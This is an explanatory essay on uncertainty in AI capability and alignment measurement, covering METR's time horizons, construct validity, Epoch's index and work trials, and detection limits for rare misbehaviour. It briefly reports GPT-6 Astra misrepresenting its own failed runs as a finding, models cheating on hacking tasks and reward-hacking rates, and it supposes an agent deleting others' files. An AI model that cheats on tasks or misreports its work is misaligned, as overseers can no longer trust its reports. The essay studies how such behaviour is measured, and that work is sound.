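METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR researcher commented that the true figure could just as well be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test suite had few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for many of those were guesses.

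Only 19 tasks in the suite took people more than 8 hours by METR's estimates. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four of them reliably. When a bootstrap sample happens to leave out the hard ones, the model fails almost none of the remaining tasks, and the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task. This is the same saturation problem that affects percentage scores, and it explains why the upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

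The intervals are lopsided. For Opus 4.6, the lower limit is the estimate divided by 2.3 and the upper limit is the estimate multiplied by 5.5, so no single ± value can describe both. A supplement to the GUM recommends simulation in such cases, and METR's method is close to that.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026 and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. It published no more points using the suite.

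#### A mistake that the bootstrap couldn't reveal

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software fitted the curve with a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often add such penalties to keep a fitted curve from following noise, but this one was a mistake that made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve tends to cross 50% later for a strong model and earlier for a weak one. METR reported in a note that month that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

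The bootstrap refitted the curve with the same penalty every time, so resampling could not reveal the penalty's effect. Repeated weighing likewise cannot reveal that a bathroom scale always reads 2 kg too high. In this case the published intervals happened to be so wide that a 20% change was small by comparison.

### A budget for the time horizon

The discovery prompted METR to test its other assumptions, and the results make up a rough uncertainty budget for the time horizon.

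The shape of the curve mattered a good deal. Models sometimes fail trivial tasks. The formula treats such failures as almost impossible, so a few of them flatten the whole fitted curve. METR edited Opus 4.6's record so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited record was strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now be steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

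METR then fitted about a dozen other curves, some with a small built-in failure rate for easy tasks and some with no fixed shape. Among the reasonable ones, estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and about 2 for its 80% horizon. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family. A version of the original formula in which all models share one slope predicted best.

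A few tasks can also shift the estimate. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Contamination could explain it, but METR considers the scores legitimate because Anthropic told it that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and because Opus 4.6 is good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

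#### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human times as exact in its calculation, although they are among the least certain inputs. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4.

This noise widens the interval and probably also biases the horizons of the strongest models upwards. A task with a recorded time of 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that somebody overestimated than a longer one that somebody underestimated, because it is at the top of the list. The longest tasks are therefore probably a little shorter than recorded, which would make those horizons too high. METR tried to measure the effect by adding more noise to the times, watching how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. For instance, if doubling the noise variance raised a horizon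 by 43%, removing the noise should divide it by 1.43, a reduction of 30%. METR suggests a reduction of about that size for the leading models, but it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, which made the intervals 14% wider. If that uncertainty is independent of the other sources, it is √(1.14² − 1), or 55%, as large as everything METR already counted. A component that large widens the intervals by only 14% because independent uncertainties combine as the root sum of squares.

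The 14% covers only errors that differ from task to task. A systematic error is more damaging. If METR's contractors are all slower than the people a reader has in mind, every task time and every horizon is too long by the same factor. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

If someone works on a task for six hours and gives up, the task would probably take that person more than six hours, but METR ignores the attempt on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, a change in the opposite direction from most of METR's checks.

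| Component | Effect on 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually 5–10% either way, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |
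| Systematic error in human times | Up to a factor of 2.3 either way, if the error is as large as the spread between people |

METR's published intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from random variation between attempts. METR found that its alternative analyses generally stayed inside those intervals, which is reassuring, but this is partly because the intervals are wide. METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. The rows also overlap (capping long tasks is a crude way to deal with noise in the human times), so it would be a mistake to combine them all as if they were independent.

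Uncertainties stated as factors multiply, so the GUM recipe applies to their logarithms. For example, a factor of 2 with k = 2 has a standard uncertainty of ln 2 / 2, or 0.35. If a factor of 2.3 is the outer limit of the systematic error, and every value inside it is equally likely on the logarithmic scale, its standard uncertainty is ln 2.3 / √3, or 0.48. The root sum of squares of the two is 0.59, and doubling that gives an interval of a factor of 3.3 in either direction, instead of 2.

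Whether the second of these belongs in the uncertainty budget depends on the measurand. A reader who wants the time that METR's contractors would take can leave most of it out, but one who wants the time that a laboratory's own engineers would take should include it. METR acknowledges several such choices about what to measure. For example, using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would lengthen them by about 25%. The uncertainty from these choices is definitional, so further testing would not reduce it.

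### Does a longer horizon always mean the same gain?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it, so a tenfold increase in that time always adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) tested that assumption with METR's results for 26 models. It replaced the straight line with a *spline*, a curve made of joined pieces, and allowed the curve to bend but not to fall.

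The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 20-minute task in this suite is therefore hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows the two as equal steps.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on task families left out of the fit. The two splines had better average scores than a straight-line baseline under all twelve scoring methods. The gain came largely from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval. For most individual AI models, the improvement in prediction was too small to distinguish from chance. The straight line and the spline nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the study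 does little to change the estimates now under debate.

They also found that repeated attempts at a task agree more often than METR's formula implies. If attempts were independent given a task's length, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. A given model does better on some tasks than on others of the same length, so ten attempts at one task are much less informative than single attempts at ten tasks. METR's bootstrap allows for this by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts.

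The researchers plotted each model's estimated ability, stretched to fit METR's scale but not converted back into human time. The points matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than the researchers' own spline-based horizons did. So METR's chart may be an excellent plot of ability with slightly misleading labels on its vertical axis. A chart in units of ability would avoid this problem, but few readers would know what a unit meant.

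### Why the trend is firmer than its points

METR's most quoted finding is that horizons have grown exponentially. METR put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, and more recent data suggest about four. This trend seems more reliable than the individual horizons, which can have intervals as wide as Opus 4.5's. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while the horizons changed by much more.

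Much of the explanation is that correlated errors cancel. If every human time is too long by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too long by the same factor. On a logarithmic chart, all the points move up by the same distance and the slope stays the same. Only the date at which the line reaches a given level changes. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so that date shifts by about five months if horizons double every four months.

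An error that grows with task length changes the slope, but the wide range of lengths limits the effect. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Suppose the human times are right for the shortest tasks and gradually become too long, until the longest are overestimated by a factor of 2. The tasks then span 12 doublings instead of 13, and the true doubling time is about 8% longer than it appeared. Random errors in individual horizons matter even less, because they partly average out across many models.

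This protection is much weaker over short periods. The penalty that METR removed in March 2026 had inflated some recent horizons by the equivalent of a third of a doubling. That changes the doubling time by 2% or 3% across 13 doublings, but by about 12% across a single year with three doublings. In a more extreme case, the horizon appeared to jump from 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months, which implies a doubling time of less than two months. But the intervals for the two estimates overlap for most of their length, and METR had enlarged its suite and corrected the fit in between.

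In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the enlarged suite, and the new estimates generally fell inside the old intervals. This supports the older figures, but less strongly than a test on entirely new tasks would, because the two suites presumably share many tasks.

METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish faster. This would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could distort even the long-run trend. Outsiders can't test for this bias without METR's data, which ErnestScribbler has requested. METR staff have also worried that most of the longest tasks have only estimated human times. A consistent error in those estimates would especially distort the apparent acceleration of 2025, since only recent models reach tasks of that length.

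A firm trend in the past is also a poor guide to the future if several curves fit it. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 analysis by Jonas Moss, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. The curves fit about equally well and give similar values for the past, but very different forecasts. The interval around a fitted doubling time is calculated as if growth were exponential, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about which curve is right, just as a bootstrap interval doesn't account for a mistake in the formula.

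### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

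Longer tasks raise the ceiling, which should shorten the upper half of the intervals for strong models. But few people can spend weeks on a timed task, so more of the human times will have to be estimated. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond the 30 hours that the old suite covered. The line could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and a fit that assumes a straight line would not detect the change.

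The measurand itself may become vague at that length. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a month of programming is usually a collection of smaller jobs. A model that can do each job and keep good records might be able to finish the month's work. In that case, the time one person would need is no longer a good measure of the task's difficulty. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested using the time a large team would need instead.

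People have to judge the results of the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although they rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

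If researchers judged 20 designs and found none useful, the usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), would give zero, as if the result were certain. But a model that produced a useful design 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of failing all 20 times, so it would be fairer to report the success rate as "somewhere below 14%". Disagreement among the judges would add further uncertainty, which could be measured by having a second panel score the same designs.

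### What the official guides ask for

The US government's main guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments open until 31 March. Later that year, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued a guide that builds on NIST AI 800-2 and still links to the draft.

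NIST divides the practices in its document into three groups: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A statement of uncertainty belongs in the third group. NIST wrote the document mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, but also for people who only read the reports, such as procurement specialists. It asked commenters which terms the field should standardise.

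Under the International Network's guide, third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks should write down, before running any tests, why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure, including what they leave out. This amounts to defining the measurand, though not under that name. For each candidate benchmark, they should record what its developers say it measures and how well the available evidence supports that claim. If they compare a model with people, the human baseline should also be statistically robust. METR's human times only partly meet this condition.

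Several other practices in the guide would supply lines for a GUM budget. A *power analysis* shows whether there are enough items to detect the difference that matters, and it uses the same variance as the budget's line for items. Checking the grader against human marks gives a correction for the grader and the uncertainty of that correction. The log of changes made while tuning the set-up shows how much each change moved the score, which is a reasonable starting point for a Type B estimate of how much another laboratory's choices might affect it. Inspecting the items by hand, which the guide recommends where possible, can give a first estimate for errors in the answer key.

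The guide does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other documents, including NIST's. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have another reason to keep such records, because the EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility.

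## Does an evaluation measure the capability it names?

A rower and an office worker of the same height can both weigh 90 kg but carry different amounts of fat. Even with a perfect scale, a doctor who judged their body fat by weight would be misled, because weight and fat are different quantities. Benchmarks can mislead in the same way. Suppose the 200-item chemistry benchmark has a faultless answer key and grader, and a model gets 78% on every run. If the benchmark is called "chemical reasoning" but a model can answer most of the questions from memory, the 78% accurately measures something other than chemical reasoning. An uncertainty budget wouldn't show this, because its components all concern the quantity the tester defined, not the one in the benchmark's name.

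### Selectivity and construct validity

Metrology protects against this partly by specifying the measurand. An evaluation might measure the "share of these questions answered correctly under these settings", and anyone who shortens that to "reasoning" is claiming more than was measured. A second protection is *selectivity*, the VIM's term for a measuring system's ability to give values for one quantity that don't depend on the others present. One of the VIM's examples is a blood test for creatinine, whose result shouldn't change with the amount of glucose or protein in the blood. A laboratory can check this by adding glucose to a sample and measuring again.

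Few benchmarks are selective in this sense. *Measuring what Matters* reports that 21.1% of the benchmarks it reviewed require a specific output format, which can itself be difficult for a model. A correct answer may be marked wrong because a bracket is missing. The review recommends testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

Prior knowledge of a task can also affect a model's score. SpireClimb, a benchmark from Epoch AI, uses the strategy video game Slay the Spire to test how well models handle long, complex tasks. The game is almost a decade old, so models' training data contains a lot about it. The testers therefore also used the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that at the hardest setting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. Top human players win an estimated 85% and 95%,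 so the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The humans' odds of winning are 3.4 times as high in the sequel, and Astra's are 2.6 times as high. If Astra's odds had risen as much as the humans', it would have won 41% of runs in the sequel instead of 35%, which leaves only a small gap for prior knowledge to explain.

These checks work because the tester can name the interfering quantity. It is harder to say what should remain once the interference is gone, because reasoning has no equivalent of the pure creatinine that a chemist can weigh out.

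Psychologists have long had this problem with intelligence and personality. They call an attribute that nobody can observe directly a *construct*, and a test has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures the construct it is said to measure. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe (Freiesleben, 2026, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*). A test is valid if its scores show the relations that the theory predicts.

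Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it requires | Example for a chemical-reasoning benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items represent the whole concept | Problems from every branch of chemistry, including ones that are awkward to mark |
| Convergent | Scores agree with those on related tests | Models that do well also do well on another team's chemistry problems |
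| Discriminant | Scores are unrelated to tests of unrelated things | Scores don't follow skill at formatting answers |
| Predictive | Scores forecast the performance people care about | Higher-scoring models plan more syntheses that work in the laboratory |

Discriminant evidence is close to selectivity in chemistry, and convergent evidence resembles a chemist checking a result with a second method. But if two methods disagree about the amount of creatinine in a sample, at least one is wrong, whereas two reasoning tests that disagree may both be sound if "reasoning" covers two different abilities.

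### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* is the largest check so far on how benchmark developers deal with this. Its team started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out articles that, for example, introduced no benchmark or covered only a model's speed, which left 522. Experts read those and kept 445.

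The 29 reviewers split each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. A claim about mathematical reasoning depends on every step from the phenomenon to the metric.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they wanted to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of all the articles therefore gave no definition or a contested one. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, since a developer can choose one and say what it leaves out. But two benchmarks for "harmlessness" may then have different measurands, and readers can't tell this from the titles alone.

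The choice of items was another weakness. In 39.3% of cases, developers used convenience sampling, taking all (12.3%) or some (27.0%) of their items from readily available datasets. The review's recommendations cite only the 27.0%. Many developers reused earlier benchmarks (42.6%) or had language models generate items (31.2%). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request.

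Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0%, or about 71 articles, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The other 84% gave readers no statistical way to tell whether a gap between two models was due to more than chance.

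The review is itself a measurement, and its percentages are less precise than their decimal places imply. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random guessing would produce. That is equivalent to giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 76% of the time. Even so, 16.0% is so far from half that better coding would hardly change the conclusion. The automatic screening, which had an F1 score of 84% on 50 articles labelled by people, may also have dropped some eligible papers. The sample covers conference papers up to 2024, so the figures may not describe the tests that companies and government institutes ran in 2026.

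### Start from the data or from a theory?

Two proposals for improving matters approach the problem from opposite ends.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025), who also worked on the review, argues that users care about whether a model can do mathematics, not about any particular mathematics benchmark. Each benchmark has its own faults, but a statistical model can combine the results of many benchmarks into a better estimate of the ability behind the scores.

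Kearns examined two earlier methods. Social scientists use *latent factor models*, which were developed for people and explain a large table of scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so the main "ability" this method finds in them is largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists use *scaling laws*, which predict performance from a model's size or from a summary of its other scores. Scaling laws don't account for measurement error, so they treat quirks of particular benchmarks as part of the ability.

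Scores on two tests can be correlated across models only because both rise with model size, just as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated in schoolchildren because both grow with age. Suppose scores on a mathematics test and a translation test each have a correlation of 0.9 with model size, and nothing else connects them. Their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which a researcher could easily mistake for convergent evidence of a shared ability. If the observed correlation were 0.85, the correlation left after allowing for size would be only (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or 0.21.

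The *structured capabilities model* that Kearns proposes has both parts. In simplified form:

capability = effect of model size + other differences between models

score = weight × capability + measurement error

Kearns fitted it to OpenLLM Leaderboard results on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. It fitted better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise needless complexity, and the dominant factor that had acted as a proxy for model size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law method.

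Freiesleben wants researchers to start from theory and write down the expected relations before they build any benchmark. Freiesleben proposes starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities, which has three levels: narrow tasks, broad capabilities such as reasoning, and a general factor above them. One reasoning task is continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task and check that its items represent the task and that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task. If buyers will use the score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, researchers also have to show that the score predicts success at filling them in. The reasoning score is then a weighted average of the task scores.

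The average still has to be tested against the theory of human abilities. In that theory, reasoning correlates with working memory and only weakly with emotional intelligence, so scores across many models should show the same pattern. Some studies suggest that language models combine strong reasoning with weak working memory, which would conflict with the theory.

Kearns and Freiesleben disagree about what makes a combined score trustworthy. Kearns argues that combining many flawed benchmarks can reduce their errors, and that a good model of the capability explains and predicts results. Freiesleben answers that combining scores isn't enough to make the total valid, since it may leave out part of the concept or include something unrelated. They also disagree about using human abilities as a guide. Freiesleben prefers a human theory because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense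 whatever the developer intended, although the theory may need revising for machines. Kearns warns against starting by assuming that language models behave as our intuitions about people suggest, and points out that human populations have nothing like scaling laws.

Kearns's method has the advantage of having been tested on data, whereas Freiesleben only proposes a design. But good predictions across BIG-Bench Hard tasks show only that the scores share a pattern, not that the pattern should be named after a particular ability. Combining benchmarks also removes only the faults that differ between them. In the 445-benchmark review, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, so an average of many such benchmarks would still miss skills that show up only in long, open-ended answers.

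Freiesleben's method has a different weakness. When theory and scores conflict, the scores don't show whether the benchmark or the theory is at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. But if researchers may revise either one after seeing the results, they can keep the theory whatever the results. Publishing the expected correlations in advance would help. The correlations should also allow for model size. Otherwise, reasoning may correlate with emotional intelligence only because larger models do better at both. With model size included, a researcher could write Freiesleben's network first and then fit it with a model like Kearns's.

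Some philosophers of psychology would accept neither. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. In a thermometer, for example, a hotter bath makes the mercury expand. Freiesleben considers this standard too demanding for language models at present. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow skills such as addition, but none for anything as broad as reasoning.

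### The Epoch index and Epoch's own work

Buyers most need predictive evidence, but benchmark developers rarely provide it. Epoch AI has provided some by publishing a general capability index and testing models on its own staff's work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. It is based on a framework called the Rosetta Stone, from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which places models and benchmarks on a common difficulty scale. It uses the ability-minus-difficulty formula, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

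expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope s is the benchmark's discrimination. If D is 2, a model with C = 3 should score 73% when s is 1 and 88% when s is 2. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce the known scores. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty, the models don't all need to take the same tests. On 4 November 2026 Epoch changed to a Bayesian version, which starts from stated assumptions about plausible values and updates them with the data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* cites two reasons for the change, better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models.

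In the work trials, models attempt tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-centre research and planning experiments. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt per task, with no human help. The score is the share of rubric items that the output meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

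In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average scores, at 65%. The paper stresses that a task scored at 65% is still a failed task, because a manager would reject or revise the work. The score also doesn't mean that 65% of the job is automated, since models may earn points on the easy rubric items and miss the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

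The November round tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. Even the two at the top of the index fell short, so leading the index doesn't mean that a model is ready for this work. In October, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but the two roughly tied on Epoch's tasks.

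#### What so small a trial can support

The October round had 11 tasks, which is too few to separate models that are close. If one model led another by 20 points on average, the lead would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of the task-by-task gaps was below about 30 points. A few tasks on which one model did very well and the other failed could easily push the standard deviation above that. If we count only wins, one model would have to lead on at least 10 of the 11 tasks to reach significance, since nine wins would give p = 0.065.

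No model met the employee standard, but that doesn't show that none can. A model that met the standard on 24% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of failing all 11. Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score covers only the remaining work and understates how much of the original job models can do.

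We also can't conclude from a tie between two models that the index predicts real work badly in general. Predictive validity is usually a correlation across many test-takers. With six models, the correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, and it tends to be low when all the test-takers are close in ability. Height, for example, would be a poor predictor of skill within a professional basketball team, although it matters a great deal in the general population. The index may predict real work well across models that differ more in ability. Open-weight models struggled even with Epoch's well-defined tasks, and the best of them was 11 points behind the closed leaders on the cybersecurity version of the index. The October result does suggest that buyers shouldn't choose between two leading models over a few points on the index.

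A likely reason is that the index averages over different abilities. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164 when it first took the lead. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A different mix of benchmarks would have reversed the overall order. Neither mix includes much of the open-ended judgment on which models did worst in the October trial.

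### Is capability a quantity?

A deeper objection is that metrology doesn't apply to capability. People who distrust charts of AI progress often make this objection by saying there is no good y-axis.

Scales differ in the comparisons they allow. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. A *ratio* scale, such as kilograms, also has a true zero, so one object can be twice as heavy as another. Readers who compare slopes on a chart of progress are assuming at least an interval scale.

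The Epoch index has no natural unit. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds results from people to the scale so that readers have something to compare a capability score of 2.54 with. The published index has scores like 166 instead. The choice of numbers is largely free, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

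That is also true of Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the spacing is a bigger problem. Suppose three models released a year apart have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. In the simplest version of the formula, the odds of success are e^C / e^D. We could equally call e^C the capability, which would give the three models 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The gains are then 4.7 and 12.7, so progress appears to accelerate. Both scales predict the same test results, so no benchmark data can distinguish them. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, but using a familiar unit doesn't settle the spacing of ability, as the nearly flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's spline showed.

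Two 1 kg bags on one side of a balance level a 2 kg bag on the other, and this physical operation fixes the spacing between values on a scale of weight. Nobody knows how to combine the reasoning of two models in an equivalent way. Elija Perrier's *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a formal theory that would establish which comparisons between AI systems are legitimate. Perrier argues that what counts as a capability depends partly on the measuring operations and scales that people choose.

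A single scale may not even rank people and models consistently. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but score close to chance on questions like those in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single score for each can rank them correctly on both.

#### Training towards the test

Models can also change in response to the test, whereas a metal rod stays the same length whichever micrometer the customer will use. A developer can train a model on exercises in the style of a well-known benchmark, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

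Training a model on items in a benchmark's style is harder to detect than contamination, because the model need never have seen an item from the benchmark. Suppose this training raises a model's score by 10 points on the benchmark, by 10 points on new items in the same style, and by 2 points on a test of the same ability in an unfamiliar format. Comparing the old items with the new ones would reveal no problem, because both scores rose equally. The smaller gain on the third test shows that most of the improvement was specific to the style.

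The models at the top of Epoch's index still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. This could be partly because the models were trained towards tests, or because the index leaves out judgment. It isn't possible to tell from the scores how far either explanation is right.

#### Social science and mineral hardness

One response is to accept the objection and compare AI evaluation with measurement in the social sciences instead. Kearns describes a growing view, put forward by Wallach and colleagues in 2024 and Salaudeen and colleagues in 2025, that evaluating AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face. Economists measure inflation by defining a basket of goods, which they publish, debate and revise. They don't expect to find one true rate, but the resulting figure is still useful to a central bank. On this view, the choice of tasks in a capability index should be debated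 just as openly, and construct validity provides the vocabulary for that debate.

Another response is that metrology covers more kinds of quantity than the objection assumes. In 1812 the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs ranked minerals by which could scratch which, with talc at 1, quartz at 7, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. The steps are very unequal. Measured with modern instruments, the gap in hardness between corundum and diamond is much larger than the gap between topaz, at 8, and corundum. The scale has no unit, but a geologist can still use it to tell quartz from calcite. The VIM recognises such *ordinal quantities*, and its examples include Rockwell hardness and the octane number of petrol. It states that they have no units and that differences and ratios between them have no physical meaning.

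An ordinal scale is enough for many decisions about AI. A safety team may only need to know whether a new model is more capable at hacking than a reference model it has already studied. But an ordinal scale can't show that one model is twice as capable as another, or that progress has doubled in speed.

The comparison with minerals holds only if test results agree with one another, as Mohs's scratch tests do. Topaz scratches quartz, quartz scratches apatite, and topaz also scratches apatite. To check AI results for similar consistency, testers can see whether models that pass the hard items in a set nearly always pass the easy ones, and whether different sets of items rank the models alike. Narrow capabilities have a fair chance of passing both checks. General capability already fails the second, because between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, one led in mathematics and the other in software.

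## What changes when the property tested is alignment?

*Alignment* is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Tests of alignment mostly measure what a model tends to do, not what it can do. A model that repairs a difficult software fault once has shown that it can, but completing one task without cheating doesn't show that a model won't cheat on the next.

When the property tested is alignment, the measurand is the rate at which the model misbehaves across all the situations it will encounter in use. Nobody has a list of those situations. The worst behaviour is also likely to be rare, but it can still matter. An agent that deletes other people's files in one task out of 10,000 will do so about 100 times a day if it handles a million tasks a day.

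Too little elicitation lowers scores on tests of both capabilities and harmful tendencies. Developers have good reason to notice when a test underestimates their model's abilities, but less reason to notice when it underestimates a harmful tendency, because the low score looks like good news.

### The detection limit

In chemistry, the detection limit is the smallest amount of a substance that an analysis can reliably distinguish from none. A chemist who finds less than that reports "not detected" instead of zero. Alignment tests have a similar limit, which depends on the number of runs.

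Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent runs. The chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a behaviour never appears in 300 runs, a tester can rule out only rates above about 1%. The tester needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behaviour at least once. Seeing it exactly once in those runs would still be compatible with a rate anywhere from about one in a million to one in 5,400.

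Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts, one for each combination of model, task and prompt. With the ordinary prompt, all but one model cheated at least once. The exception had 23 clean attempts, so its true cheating rate could be as high as 12%. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. The 0% would rule out true rates above 3% if it came from 100 independent runs, and above 0.3% if it came from 1,000.

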